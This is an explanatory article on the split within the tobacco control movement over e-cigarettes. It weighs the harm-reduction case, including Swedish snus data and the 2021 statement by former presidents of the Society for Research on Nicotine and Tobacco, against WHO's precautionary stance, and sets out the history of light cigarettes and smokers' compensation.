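# The dispute over e-cigarettes and harm reduction in the tobacco control movement

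## Smoking, nicotine and the movement against tobacco before vaping

E-cigarettes have divided the tobacco control movement, made up of the researchers, charities, health bodies and officials who spent decades working together to reduce smoking. An e-cigarette, or vape, is a battery-powered device that heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol to inhale. It burns no tobacco. Some people in the movement want smokers who do not quit to switch to vapes. Others want governments to restrict vapes tightly or ban them, because they want nicotine use itself to end and because cigarette companies now sell vapes too. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Around 1.2 billion people use tobacco, so a policy that moves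 even a small share of them off cigarettes, or a small share of teenagers onto them, substantially changes the number of deaths.

### Smoke and nicotine

Smokers smoke for the nicotine, but most of the deaths come from the rest of the smoke, which contains tar, carbon monoxide and dozens of chemicals that cause cancer. People who distrust e-cigarettes accept this too. TobaccoTactics' *Harm Reduction*, by University of Bath researchers who track the tobacco industry and are deeply suspicious of it, places nicotine products along a "spectrum of harm", with cigarettes at the top and nicotine replacement therapy (licensed patches, gum and similar medicines that supply nicotine to people who are quitting) at the bottom. Snus, a moist Scandinavian tobacco that users tuck under the lip, is also towards the bottom; it is tobacco and delivers nicotine, but it is not burned.

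Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds and briefly lifts mood and attention. As the nicotine level falls, a regular smoker grows restless and irritable until the next cigarette. Health officials were slow to treat this as a full addiction. Cigarette makers had spent years studying how nicotine kept their customers smoking, but the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesperson on public health, did not devote a report to nicotine addiction until 1988. The Surgeon General's *E-Cigarette Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2016) recounts how researchers who had studied other drugs applied their methods to cigarettes and found nicotine comparable to heroin and cocaine in addictiveness.

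Besides being addictive, nicotine crosses the placenta and can harm a developing fetus. WHO says it also raises cardiovascular risk and can impair attention and learning in adolescents, whose brains are still developing. Liquid nicotine is poisonous if swallowed. US poison centres took 271 calls about e-cigarettes in 2011 and 3,783 in 2014, and about half of the calls concerned children under five.

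Whether nicotine does lasting damage to a healthy adult is more contentious. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body of British doctors, holds that there is little evidence of long-term physical harm from nicotine itself, as distinct from the other substances in smoke. Stanton Glantz (2024), an American tobacco researcher and one of the best-known critics of e-cigarettes, objects in *Why does the Royal College of Physicians report on ecigs and harm reduction…* that the College reached this view from a small fraction of the relevant studies. The question is hard to settle because most people who have taken nicotine for decades took it by smoking. It matters less for smokers who switch to vaping, because they were already taking nicotine, than for people who have never smoked, such as teenagers who start vaping and take on whatever risk nicotine carries.

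### How an e-cigarette works

The device's main parts are a battery, a reservoir of liquid, a heating element and a mouthpiece. When the user draws on it or presses a button, the battery sends current through a small metal coil, which heats a wick soaked in liquid from the reservoir. The liquid is mostly propylene glycol, glycerin or both, with nicotine and flavourings dissolved in it. It evaporates and then condenses into fine droplets, which the user inhales.

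E-cigarette vapour lacks most of what makes smoke deadly because nothing burns. The U.S. Surgeon General, a critic of e-cigarettes, accepted in 2016 that the vapour generally contains fewer toxicants than smoke, but said it was not harmless "water vapor". Strong heat can break the solvents down into formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and one laboratory study found ten times as much of it at 150°C as at ambient temperature. Researchers disagreed about whether any user would tolerate the taste of vapour that hot.

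The term "e-cigarette" also covers many different devices. The earliest models looked like cigarettes, with a white body and tan mouthpiece. Pen-shaped devices with larger refillable tanks followed, and then boxy ones with powerful batteries that hobbyists customised. Manufacturers fix the liquid and nicotine strength in closed systems, while open systems let users mix their own liquid and adjust the voltage. Researchers counted 466 brands and more than 7,000 flavours in January 2014. A finding about one device at one setting may be of little use in judging another, and this has been a problem for researchers ever since.

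### What the movement was and what it won

The case against cigarettes began with lung cancer. After the Second World War, the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill gave questionnaires to cancer patients in London hospitals and found that heavy smoking was common among those with lung cancer but not those with other cancers. Wynder and Graham found much the same in the United States. Doll and Hill then recorded the smoking habits of British doctors and followed them to see who fell ill. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians published *Smoking and Health*, which, with the help of television, brought the findings to the world's attention. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out two years later.

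*E-Cigarettes and the Comparative Politics of Harm Reduction* (Berridge, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the coalition that grew up around these reports in Britain, the United States and Australia. In Britain, it included Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a campaigning group that learned its media tactics partly from the American consumer movement. In the United States, charities such as the American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids worked alongside federal bodies, chiefly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. In Australia, cancer councils led the lobbying, with help from activists who defaced cigarette billboards and received light fines from sympathetic magistrates.

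They wanted largely the same things: higher taxes, an end to advertising, smoke-free workplaces and public places, and campaigns to persuade smokers to stop. Some of their best arguments were simple facts. In Australia, Nigel Gray and David Hill showed that the favourite cigarette brand of teenage smokers in each state was the one that sponsored the state's most popular football teams. Gray later persuaded the government of Victoria to replace the sponsors' money with tobacco tax. In 1981 the *British Medical Journal* published work by Hirayama and others which found that non-smoking women were far more likely to get lung cancer if their husbands smoked heavily. Smokers could no longer claim that they harmed nobody else, and bans on smoking indoors followed over the next decades.

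Before the movement came to treat cigarette companies as the enemy, some of its British founders used industry statistics and, like many American officials, hoped for a "safer cigarette". Those hopes were disappointed, and American court cases then revealed that the companies had lied for decades about the dangers of smoking and manipulated nicotine levels to keep customers addicted. By the end of the twentieth century, most campaigners agreed that smokers should quit outright and that nobody should trust the industry.

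The movement did very well by its own measure. Counter Tobacco's *New Surgeon General's Report* (2016) credits the effort that began in 1964 with preventing more than 8 million premature deaths in the United States, though this estimate depends on how many Americans would otherwise have kept smoking. In Australia, the adult smoking rate fell from 35 percent in 1980 to just over 20 percent in 2010, before e-cigarettes were widely available. Australians who favor abstinence have cited that record ever since to argue that the old methods are enough.

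### The Framework Convention

WHO's member states turned this programme into international law by adopting the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) in 2003. It came into force in 2005. Its 183 parties (182 countries and the European Union) cover more than 90 percent of the world's population. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The parties meet as the Conference of the Parties (COP) to decide how to apply the treaty.

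Much of the treaty concerns demand for tobacco, and since 2007 WHO has promoted those provisions under the acronym MPOWER: monitor tobacco use, protect people from smoke, offer help to quit, warn of the dangers, enforce advertising bans and raise taxes. Article 5.3 also requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the commercial interests of the industry. TobaccoTactics interprets it as requiring them to exclude tobacco companies and their front groups from policy-making altogether. It therefore matters a great deal who makes an e-cigarette, because on this reading a cigarette company that makes one has no place in the discussion of how to regulate it.

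The number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to the *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The world's population grew by about a third over those years. In *Govts warned as tobacco-induced deaths exceed 8 million*, Musenze cites a WHO figure that 300 million fewer people smoke than would if smoking rates had stayed the same since the treaty took force in 2005. This figure doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the treaty, since smoking was already falling in many rich countries before then.

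Governments have also applied the programme unevenly. Smoke-free laws that WHO counts as comprehensive protect about a third of the world's people. Only 41 countries, with 12 percent of the world's population, tax cigarettes as heavily as WHO recommends. Just 31 countries offer comprehensive help with quitting and pay at least part of the cost, even though counselling and medication can more than double a person's chance of success. In the countries that WHO's partners have surveyed, over 60 percent of smokers on average say they intend to quit. Many of them will try and fail, and the dispute over e-cigarettes centres on what to offer those people.

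### The arrival of the e-cigarette

The treaty's negotiators could hardly have provided for e-cigarettes. Herbert Gilbert, an American, had applied for a patent on a "smokeless nontobacco cigarette" in 1963, but the Chinese pharmacist Hon Lik developed the modern device in 2003, the year the treaty was adopted. The company Ruyan began selling it in China in 2004, and some smokers there took it up as a way to quit. Berridge and colleagues date its entry into the world market to between 2003 and 2008. It reached the United States around 2006 or 2007. Small independent firms sold it there, at first only online and then from kiosks in shopping malls.

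The cigarette companies entered the e-cigarette market later, mostly through acquisitions. Lorillard acquired the American brand blu in 2012. Imperial Tobacco bought Ruyan's intellectual property for $75 million in August 2013, and Reynolds American launched its own brand, VUSE, late that year. Altria, the maker of Marlboro in the United States, had MarkTen. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, five brands made up about 80 percent of e-cigarette sales in the American shops that market researchers tracked at the end of 2014, and cigarette companies owned three of the five. That figure excluded specialist vape shops, which sold mainly the products of independent firms. Vape shops and other untracked outlets accounted for some $1.1 billion of a market worth about $2.5 billion.

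Doctors who first came across vaping in 2009 saw a product that threatened the cigarette companies. By 2014 those companies were selling e-cigarettes, and doctors new to vaping saw it as part of their business. Both impressions were accurate at the time, and people in the debate still hold both.

### The two camps

Harm reduction means reducing the damage a behaviour does without requiring people to stop it. The idea comes from drug policy. When HIV spread among people who inject drugs in the 1980s, some health services began to hand out clean needles. The users went on injecting, but fewer caught the virus. Supporters of harm reduction in tobacco control apply the same reasoning to cigarettes and want smokers who do not quit to switch to less harmful nicotine products, especially e-cigarettes.

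The abstinence camp wants policy to end nicotine use, and wants e-cigarettes tightly restricted or banned. Many of its members would instead call their view precautionary, meaning that governments should act before harm appears if a product's long-term risks are unknown. They also fear losing the gains the movement has already made. Daily Sabah's *1 in 5 adults still smoke despite global drop, WHO warns* quotes Etienne Krug, a WHO director, as saying in 2025 that companies market e-cigarettes as harm reduction but "are hooking kids on nicotine earlier". WHO had just made its first estimate of vaping worldwide, at more than 100 million people, 15 million of them adolescents.

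Each camp holds a range of views, and many people belong to neither. Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues, in *Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates* (2021), studied 121 submissions to two Scottish consultations and interviewed 26 people from health bodies, charities, universities and industry. Interviewees called the debate "nasty" and "horrible". One academic recalled a time when "we knew who the enemy was" and complained that people in public health were now fighting each other. Yet most interviewees held no fixed position and said that new evidence could change their minds. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the finding suggests that the most outspoken people make the two camps look more sharply divided than they are.

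Some organisations have held parts of both positions at once. In its 2016 statement *Surgeon General's report confirms youth should not use e-cigarettes*, the American anti-smoking charity Truth Initiative called for keeping the devices away from the young and argued that well-regulated products could help the country's 36.5 million smokers quit or switch.

Both camps accept that smoking is far worse than not smoking, and that the best thing for a smoker is to quit altogether. They also agree that children should not vape. The Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024), a leading statement of the harm-reduction case, calls for prompt measures to curb youth vaping, as long as they do not undermine adults who vape to quit smoking. In the Scottish study, 22 of the organisations represented in the interviews had taken a position on sales to under-18s, and 21 of them,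 including tobacco companies, wanted restrictions. The same group was divided on vaping in public places, with seven in favour of restrictions and ten against.

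## The case for switching smokers to e-cigarettes

Supporters of harm reduction argue that people smoke for the nicotine, but the smoke kills them. In their view, many smokers can't or don't want to give up nicotine, and getting it without the smoke would remove most of the danger. They conclude that keeping such a product from smokers, or telling them it is as bad as a cigarette, leaves some people smoking who would otherwise have switched, and that some of those people will die from smoking.

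### Russell's argument

Michael Russell, a South African psychiatrist working in London, argued for the first of these claims long before e-cigarettes went on sale. According to his obituary in *News analysis*, he concluded in 1971 that nicotine was what drove people to smoke, and by 1974 he could measure it precisely in smokers' blood. He came to see that smokers adjust how they smoke to maintain their usual level of nicotine, so someone given a weaker cigarette tends to puff harder or smoke more.

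In *Low-tar medium-nicotine cigarettes*, Russell (1976) doubted that it made sense to expect people who could not stop smoking to accept cigarettes with hardly any nicotine. Tar and nicotine were closely correlated (0.93) in the British brands of the day, so smokers who wanted less tar had to accept less nicotine too. Russell proposed cutting the average tar yield from 18 milligrams to about 6 while keeping nicotine at 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams. Just over a third of British smokers smoked one of two popular brands, and they could already have cut their tar by more than 20 percent, with no loss of nicotine, by changing to another brand.

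*Clinical study protocol on electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches for smoking cessation* quotes Russell's best-known line as "People smoke for the nicotine, but they die from the tar." He also persuaded a drug company to make the first nicotine gum and designed a randomised trial to test it. E-cigarettes rest on the same reasoning as the gum, and both go further than the cigarette he proposed, which would still have burned tobacco.

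The claim that many smokers will not quit rests mostly on experience. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a 2006 paper, points out that about 45 million Americans still smoked after forty years of campaigning. The available help required them to give up nicotine, and the labels on patches and gum limited their use to 10 to 12 weeks. The paper argues that smokers who could not manage this faced a choice to "quit or die". Opponents can reply that smoking kept falling under the old methods. But supporters do not generally want to drop those methods, and *The Case in Favor of E-Cigarettes for Tobacco Harm Reduction* proposes vaping as an addition to them. The argument is strongest for people who have tried to quit several times and failed. A smoker who was about to give up nicotine anyway gains little from vaping and may stay dependent for longer.

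### The continuum of risk and the clean needle

Supporters rank nicotine products on a "continuum of risk" that runs from cigarettes, the most harmful, down to patches and gum. They place vapes, like snus, much nearer to patches than to cigarettes. They want policy to follow this ranking, with the heaviest taxes and the tightest rules on products that people burn, so they judge a new product by comparing it with smoking. Etter (2015) writes in *E-cigarettes*, "Vaporizers do not need to be safe, only safer than cigarettes."

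In a speech in New York in September 2026, Cliff Douglas said that if he could redesign tobacco policy from scratch, its overriding aim would be to reduce exposure to combustion as fast as possible, and taxes, prices and enforcement would all reflect differences in risk. Douglas worked on the lawsuits that American states brought against the tobacco companies in the 1990s and later ran tobacco control at the American Cancer Society. 2Firsts' *Cliff Douglas* (2026), a trade-press report of the speech, notes that he also led the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, since renamed Global Action to End Smoking, from 2023 to 2025. The tobacco industry had earlier funded the foundation.

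The continuum describes the risk to one user and leaves out how many people take up a product. A fairly low-risk product can do a lot of harm if millions of non-smokers adopt it. Vapes also don't all belong at the same point on the continuum. Benn McGrady, a WHO lawyer, told NPR in 2025 that products differ so much that it is "not responsible" to generalise about their risks.

The camp's moral precedent is needle exchange. Derek Yach, who helped to draft WHO's tobacco treaty and later became the first head of the same industry-funded foundation, makes the comparison in the NPR report, which GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, carried in November 2025. Health services give clean needles to people who still inject drugs, and Yach thinks doctors should likewise promote vapes to smokers. The reasoning applies well to a smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit. A health service that refused him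 a vape because he ought to give up nicotine would repeat the mistake that needle exchange was meant to correct.

Still, a clean needle prevents an infection each time someone uses it in place of a dirty one, whereas a vape helps only if the smoker cuts down on cigarettes or, preferably, quits them. Clinics also give needles to people who already inject, while companies sell vapes to anyone of age, in flavours that teenagers like. In a position paper the same month, WHO complained that the industry was "misappropriating" a medical idea to mass-market a harmful product.

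### Snus in Sweden

Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and e-cigarettes have not been on sale long enough for their effects to show up clearly in death rates. Supporters therefore cite snus use in Sweden as evidence about whole populations. Swedish men took up snus in the nineteenth century, and when Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it won an exemption from the bloc's ban on selling it. Snus overtook cigarettes among Swedish men in 1996, according to GSTHR, a pro-harm-reduction project.

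Many Swedes still use nicotine, but few smoke. In 2025, about 24 percent of the population used nicotine daily in some form, according to *Self-reported smoking and snus use habits 2003–2025* (2026) from CAN, a Swedish council that monitors drug use. In the past month, 29 percent of men and 14 percent of women had used snus, including newer pouches that contain nicotine but no tobacco leaf. Only about 5 percent of the population smoked daily, down from 16 percent in 2003, and another 5 percent smoked occasionally.

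In 2020 the age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer was 35.0 per 100,000 among Swedish men, compared with 72.9 among men in the EU as a whole. The next lowest rate was Luxembourg's, at 49.2, according to Eurostat's *Cancer statistics* (2023).

Ramström and Wikmans (2014), in *Mortality attributable to tobacco among men in Sweden and other European countries*, tried to find out whether snus was the reason. They took WHO's estimates of deaths from tobacco in 2004 and compared people in their sixties:

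| Deaths from tobacco per 100,000, ages 60–69 | Sweden | Lowest other EU country | Median of other EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 222 | 378 | 550 |
| Women | 173 | 14 | 115 |

Swedish men had a lower death rate from tobacco than men anywhere else in the EU, while the rate for Swedish women did not stand out. Both lived under the same tobacco laws, but only the men had taken up snus in large numbers. Those laws were not especially strict. Sweden scored 51 out of 100 on a scale of European tobacco policies, compared with 77 for the leading country. The men's advantage was greatest at the ages where snus had displaced the most smoking. Swedish men aged 45 to 59 died from tobacco at 15 percent of the European rate, compared with 42 percent for those in their seventies.

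This is suggestive, but it isn't proof. WHO estimated tobacco deaths from lung cancer deaths, which track smoking, so if snus kills people through heart disease, the method would mostly miss those deaths. The Swedish Cancer Society's *Swedish Tobacco Policy* cites research linking snus to diabetes and to a higher risk of dying from a heart attack or stroke. The evidence on mouth cancer is more reassuring. A pooled analysis of more than 418,000 Swedish men, described in *Nicotine pouches, oral cancer and tobacco harm reduction*, found no significant link with snus.

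Swedish men are also healthier in ways unrelated to tobacco. *Using data on snus use in Sweden to compare different modelling approaches* compared them with men in seven European countries where the share of men who smoked was about the same as the share of Swedish men who used any tobacco. Men in those countries died more often from smoking-related diseases, but also from diseases unrelated to smoking. A simple comparison therefore overstates the benefit of snus.

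The comparison with women is also weaker than it looks. In some EU countries hardly any women of that generation had smoked, which lowers the average against which Swedish women are compared. According to CAN's figures, daily smoking also fell further among Swedish women than among men after 2003, even though only 4 percent of women used snus in 2007. Something besides snus must have reduced smoking, at least among women. Cancerfonden credits taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free public places and a free telephone quitline. It adds that surveys account for only about half of the cigarettes sold in Sweden. That is a fair objection to the smoking figures, but not to the lung cancer figures, which come from death records.

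Studies that follow individual people might settle whether snus leads smokers to quit. Ramström and Wikmans cite several Swedish studies that found it did. But a government review, SBU's *Associations between the use of snus (moist tobacco) or electronic cigarettes* (2020), found too little good evidence to conclude that either snus or vaping changes how much smokers smoke. Given Sweden's record, it is hard to argue that a country must eliminate nicotine use before it can eliminate most smoking-related disease. It is much less clear how much of the fall in smoking was due to snus. Vapers also inhale the product, while snus users do not.

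### The case from inside the field

The fullest academic statement of the case is *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes*, which David Balfour and 14 co-authors published in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2021. All fifteen were past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main scientific society, so they are hard to dismiss as outsiders. They argued that American health bodies, journalists and politicians had concentrated on the danger to teenagers and neglected adults who smoke. In their conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tobacco Control Advocates Claim Vaping Policies Are Unbalanced, May Cause Harm*, they called concerns about youth vaping "very legitimate". But smoking was killing 480,000 Americans a year, and they thought measures against teenage vaping could also discourage adults from using vapes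 to quit.

*Current focus on preventing youth vaping could hinder adults' efforts to stop* (Baeza Bickel, 2021) is an interview with Kenneth Warner, one of the fifteen. He said that adults like the same flavours as teenagers, so a flavour ban takes away the vapes that smokers prefer. The group would instead restrict e-cigarette sales to adult-only shops, which Warner admitted would be inconvenient for smokers. They would also raise cigarette taxes sharply and tax vapes modestly. The price gap would push smokers towards vaping, while even a small tax would deter teenagers, who are the most sensitive to price.

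Their argument from justice is based on who still smokes. At the time, one American adult in seven smoked, and smokers were disproportionately people with low incomes and little education, people with mental illness or other addictions, and gay, bisexual and transgender people. Smokers with serious psychological distress live about 15 fewer years than non-smokers without such distress, and smoking may account for two thirds of the difference. Well-off Americans rarely see anyone smoke and may think the problem is over. Warner said he feared that many non-smokers ignored smokers because they didn't care much about them.

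If poorer smokers do not switch, however, vaping could widen the gap between rich and poor. Boston University's *Hispanic, Black, and Low-Income Adults Are Less Likely to Replace Smoking* reports a study that found this pattern in the United States. The same groups were also more likely to believe that vapes are worse than cigarettes, so better information might help. Price is another obstacle in poorer countries. Shapiro (2026), a committed advocate of switching, estimates in *As the new Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction report shows* that a disposable vape in these countries costs on average 2.5 times as much as the cheapest cigarettes.

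Supporters of switching argue that smokers have a right to know how the risks compare. In 2021, most American smokers believed that vaping was at least as dangerous as smoking, though the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, had concluded that vaping was probably far less dangerous. Warner partly blamed the press. A study that the presidents cited found that 70 percent of American news coverage of vaping mentioned risks to young people, while only 37 percent mentioned possible benefits to adult smokers. Companies can't correct smokers' impression, because federal law bars them from advertising a vape as less harmful than a cigarette unless the Food and Drug Administration has approved the claim.

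American officials used to be more willing to give smokers this kind of advice. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* recounts that after the first Surgeon General's report in 1964, the Surgeon General and the president of the American Medical Association both suggested that people who would not give up tobacco could switch from cigarettes to pipes or cigars. Opponents would have to concede less to accept the camp's argument about information than any of its other arguments, because a government could ban every flavour and still tell smokers accurately that vaping is less dangerous.

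K. Michael Cummings, of the Medical University of South Carolina, makes a similar argument today. He told NPR in the 2025 report that he does not want non-smokers to vape, but that a safer alternative is worth considering for someone already addicted to cigarettes. He has testified against tobacco companies more than 200 times, but says former allies now treat him as an agent of the industry.

### What the case depends on

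The case for switching depends on vapes being much less harmful than cigarettes over a lifetime of use. Supporters often cite an estimate of 95 percent less. By rough arithmetic, if vaping does 5 percent of the harm of smoking, the health gain from one smoker switching offsets the harm to 19 people who take up vaping and would otherwise have used nothing. At 20 percent of the harm, the gain offsets only four new vapers, and at 50 percent only one. *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011* describes a 2007 model of snus in Australia that gave a similar result for a product of very low risk. In that model, 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the gain from one smoker who switched.

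The case for switching also depends on smokers switching fully, and on whether they would otherwise have kept smoking. Reviews of randomised trials have found that vapes help more people quit than patches and gum do, but most vapers are not in trials. Among American adults who vaped in 2022, 26.7 percent also smoked and 32.2 percent had never been smokers, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which opposes the harm-reduction camp. The other 41 percent or so had given up cigarettes. A single survey can't show how many of those who both smoked and vaped were on their way to quitting cigarettes.

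Finally, vaping must not lead many young people to smoke who otherwise would not have. Each such person loses roughly as much health as one switcher gains, and more if vaping helped the switcher only partly. Warner answers that teenagers who vape are more inclined to take risks and might well have tried cigarettes anyway, and that smoking among the young fell at record speed while vaping spread. Douglas cites 2024 figures for Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 3.4 percent smoked and 14.8 percent vaped. Those figures fit his view that vapes are displacing cigarettes, but they do not show how many of the young vapers would otherwise have used no nicotine.

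## The case against accepting e-cigarettes, and the precedent of light cigarettes

The abstinence camp thinks first of people who do not smoke. A vape may help a middle-aged smoker, but shops sell it to everyone, and a fourteen-year-old who starts vaping takes on a risk with no health benefit. The camp argues that nobody knows what decades of vaping do to the body, that the sellers profit from addiction, and that governments already have measures that reduce smoking. Its members also remember light cigarettes, which tobacco companies offered as a less dangerous way to keep smoking. Health officials encouraged smokers to switch, but light cigarettes did not make smoking safer.

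### Acting before the harm is known

WHO (2025) set out much of this case in a position paper on harm reduction, published on 12 November, days before the parties to the tobacco treaty met in Geneva. It argues that the risks of vapes and similar products will become clear only over time and through impartial study. Millions of people were already smoking cigarettes when researchers showed that smoking caused lung cancer. If vaping causes a disease that takes thirty years to appear, a government that waits for proof will by then have a large population of addicted users, whereas one that restricts vapes and later learns that they are fairly harmless can relax its rules. Opponents therefore want sellers to prove that a product is safe before it spreads.

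This reasoning is strong for people who have never smoked but much weaker for smokers, because cigarettes kill up to half of their long-term users, and a smoker who dies while researchers gather evidence cannot benefit from relaxed rules later. WHO's paper never compares the risk of vaping with that of smoking. It advises users of any nicotine product to quit with proven methods, such as nicotine replacement therapy and telephone quitlines, but this advice is of limited use to someone who has tried them and failed. *World Health Organization Explicitly Rejects Harm Reduction in Tobacco Control* (2025), a blog post by a supporter of switching, accuses WHO of endangering millions of lives.

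WHO accepts harm reduction in other areas of public health, where health agencies run the programmes and monitor them closely. A doctor prescribing a licensed vape to a smoker would come close to that model, but a corner shop selling mango-flavoured vapes does not.

The International Pediatric Association, which represents children's doctors worldwide, had gone further a month earlier. Its official statement, *E-Cigarettes and the Nicotine Epidemic* (Arora, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), called for comprehensive bans or stringent regulation. It said that vaping is associated with cancer and with diseases of the heart, lungs and mouth, and that people who both vape and smoke face greater risks than people who only smoke. It also concluded that vapes are not an effective harm reduction strategy for adults. Stanton Glantz was one of its twelve authors.

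WHO's claim that the long-term risk is unknown is easier to defend than the paediatricians' claim that the harm is already visible. Most adults who vape have also smoked, and some switched because smoking had made them ill, so an association between vaping and disease may partly reflect their earlier smoking. The statement's discussion of quitting relies on "real-world studies" of vapes as consumer products. That wording leaves out the randomised trials in which vapes did better than patches and gum.

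### Young users and the companies' motives

WHO estimates that children aged 13 to 15 are on average nine times more likely than adults to vape, although a product meant to help smokers quit ought to sell mainly to adults who smoke. It blames flavours and social media promotion. Paediatricians add that parents and teachers often miss the devices because some look like pens, USB sticks or make-up and give off no smell. *International Society of Pediatric Respiratory Diseases (INSPiRED) call to action*, by Soto-Martínez and other specialists in children's lungs, calls for a worldwide ban on sales. In August 2026 Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health announced a review that linked vaping in children to breathing problems and smoking (*Vaping linked to respiratory problems and smoking in children, major review finds*, 2026).

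Youth vaping has risen in some places but fallen in the United States. *International Pediatric Association publishes position paper* (2025), Glantz's announcement of the paediatricians' statement, reports that the share of American middle and high school students who vaped fell from 7.7 percent in 2023 to 5.9 percent in 2024. However, about a quarter of those who still vaped did so every day, so they were no longer just experimenting.

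Opponents also argue that tobacco companies have an incentive to promote vaping, because they lose customers who quit nicotine but keep those who switch to e-cigarettes. According to TobaccoTactics, British American Tobacco has described its newer products as an "additive opportunity" that could bring in new nicotine users and give smokers something to use where smoking isn't allowed. A smoker who vapes in a restaurant and smokes on the way home buys both products, with little benefit to their health.

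Opponents of accepting e-cigarettes can cite the tobacco treaty in reply to people who regard nicotine addiction without smoke as a minor problem. Article 5.2(b) obliges governments to adopt policies for preventing and reducing "tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction and exposure to tobacco smoke", which makes addiction a target in its own right. But the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025) acknowledges that the treaty's parties had never specifically considered what the words about nicotine addiction require of them.

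### The measures governments already have

Taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans have a long record and add no new product to the market. Tobacco use among the world's women fell from 11 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2024, according to PAHO. Most governments still tax cigarettes less than WHO recommends, and few offer smokers much help quitting. Opponents of e-cigarettes can fairly say that these measures have not failed in places that have never fully tried them. If governments permit vapes at all, WHO wants them to apply the same measures and also to ban flavourings, limit nicotine concentrations and prohibit online sales.

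Most people who support switching to vapes also want these measures for cigarettes, but object to treating vapes the same way. Whether the old measures are enough also depends on how long one is willing to wait, since today's heavy smokers would keep smoking for years even if smoking declined steadily.

### Filters and the smoking machine

The light cigarette began as a response to the cancer studies of the early 1950s. Surveys of patients had linked smoking to cancer, and researchers found that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice produced tumours. Many smokers quit, but most could not or did not try. Manufacturers added filters, and health officials reasoned that cigarettes that delivered less tar would cause less cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), known as Monograph 13, calls this a valid conclusion,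 but the officials were wrong to think that smokers would actually get less tar.

The tar and nicotine ratings of light cigarettes came from a smoking machine. Under the method that the US Federal Trade Commission adopted, the machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A laboratory then measured the tar and nicotine. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare one cigarette with another, and the settings did not match how people smoke. Across 32 later studies, smokers took an average puff of 43 millilitres every 34 seconds.

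Companies had many ways to lower the machine's reading. The machine took fewer puffs from a faster-burning cigarette. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop earlier, though a person could keep smoking the tobacco underneath. Most importantly, companies put rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. The machine held the cigarette without covering these holes, so air came in and diluted the smoke.

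The sales-weighted average tar reading for American cigarettes fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Companies sold brands with readings below about 15 milligrams as "light" and those with the lowest readings as "ultra-light".

### How smokers got their nicotine back

Michael Russell had noticed that smokers puff harder or smoke more when a cigarette is weak, which researchers call compensation. Smoke carries tar and nicotine together, so smokers who get their usual nicotine this way also get most of the usual tar.

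Marlboro Lights, a best-selling brand, show how little effort it took. About 23 percent of each puff was air from the vents, so the machine's 35-millilitre puff contained only 27 millilitres of undiluted smoke. To get a full 35 millilitres of smoke, a person had to divide 35 by 0.77, the share of the puff that was smoke:

35 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 45 millilitres

The average smoker in those 32 studies already took puffs of 43 millilitres. The calculation assumes that the vents admit the same share of air however hard someone draws, but that share falls when they draw harder, so a slightly smaller puff than calculated would be enough.

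By the same calculation, however, a smoker of Carlton 100s, an ultra-light brand whose puffs were 83 percent air, would have needed a puff of 206 millilitres, which is hardly possible. Smokers of such brands could instead cover the vents, often without knowing they were there. In one experiment, women took in more than three times as much carbon monoxide from a Carlton when they covered the vents with their lips as when they left them open. Covering the vents of a Marlboro Light made no measurable difference. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, a paper on a national survey, gives covered vents as a leading reason why light cigarettes failed, but Monograph 13 indicates that covering vents mattered mainly for the weakest brands, which few people bought.

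The evidence that smokers of light cigarettes inhale more deeply is also weaker than many accounts suggest. *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes* found no relation between a cigarette's tar yield and how people breathed after a puff. There is better evidence that smokers of light cigarettes take larger and more frequent puffs.

Researchers can measure the overall effect with cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and which stays in the blood much longer. Zacny and Stitzer moved ten smokers between brands for five days at a time. When the machine's nicotine reading fell by 60 percent, from 1.0 to 0.4 milligrams, the smokers' cotinine fell by only 25 percent, so they had compensated for a little under three fifths of the loss. In larger and longer experiments, compensation was around 80 percent.

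People who chose their own brands compensated even more. Jarvis and colleagues tested the saliva of 2,031 English smokers and estimated how much nicotine they took from each cigarette:

| Average nicotine per cigarette, by machine | Average nicotine per cigarette, taken in by smokers |
|---|---|
| 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| 0.57 mg | 1.22 mg |
| 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

Machine tests measured more than six times as much nicotine from the strongest group of brands as from the weakest, but the difference in smokers' bodies was 12 percent.

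Compensation was not always complete. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* found that men in Japan who smoked the weakest brands had a little over half the cotinine of men who smoked the strongest, rather than the one eleventh expected from the nicotine yields on the packets. Smokers of weak brands were also the most inclined to quit, so some of them may simply have been lighter smokers.

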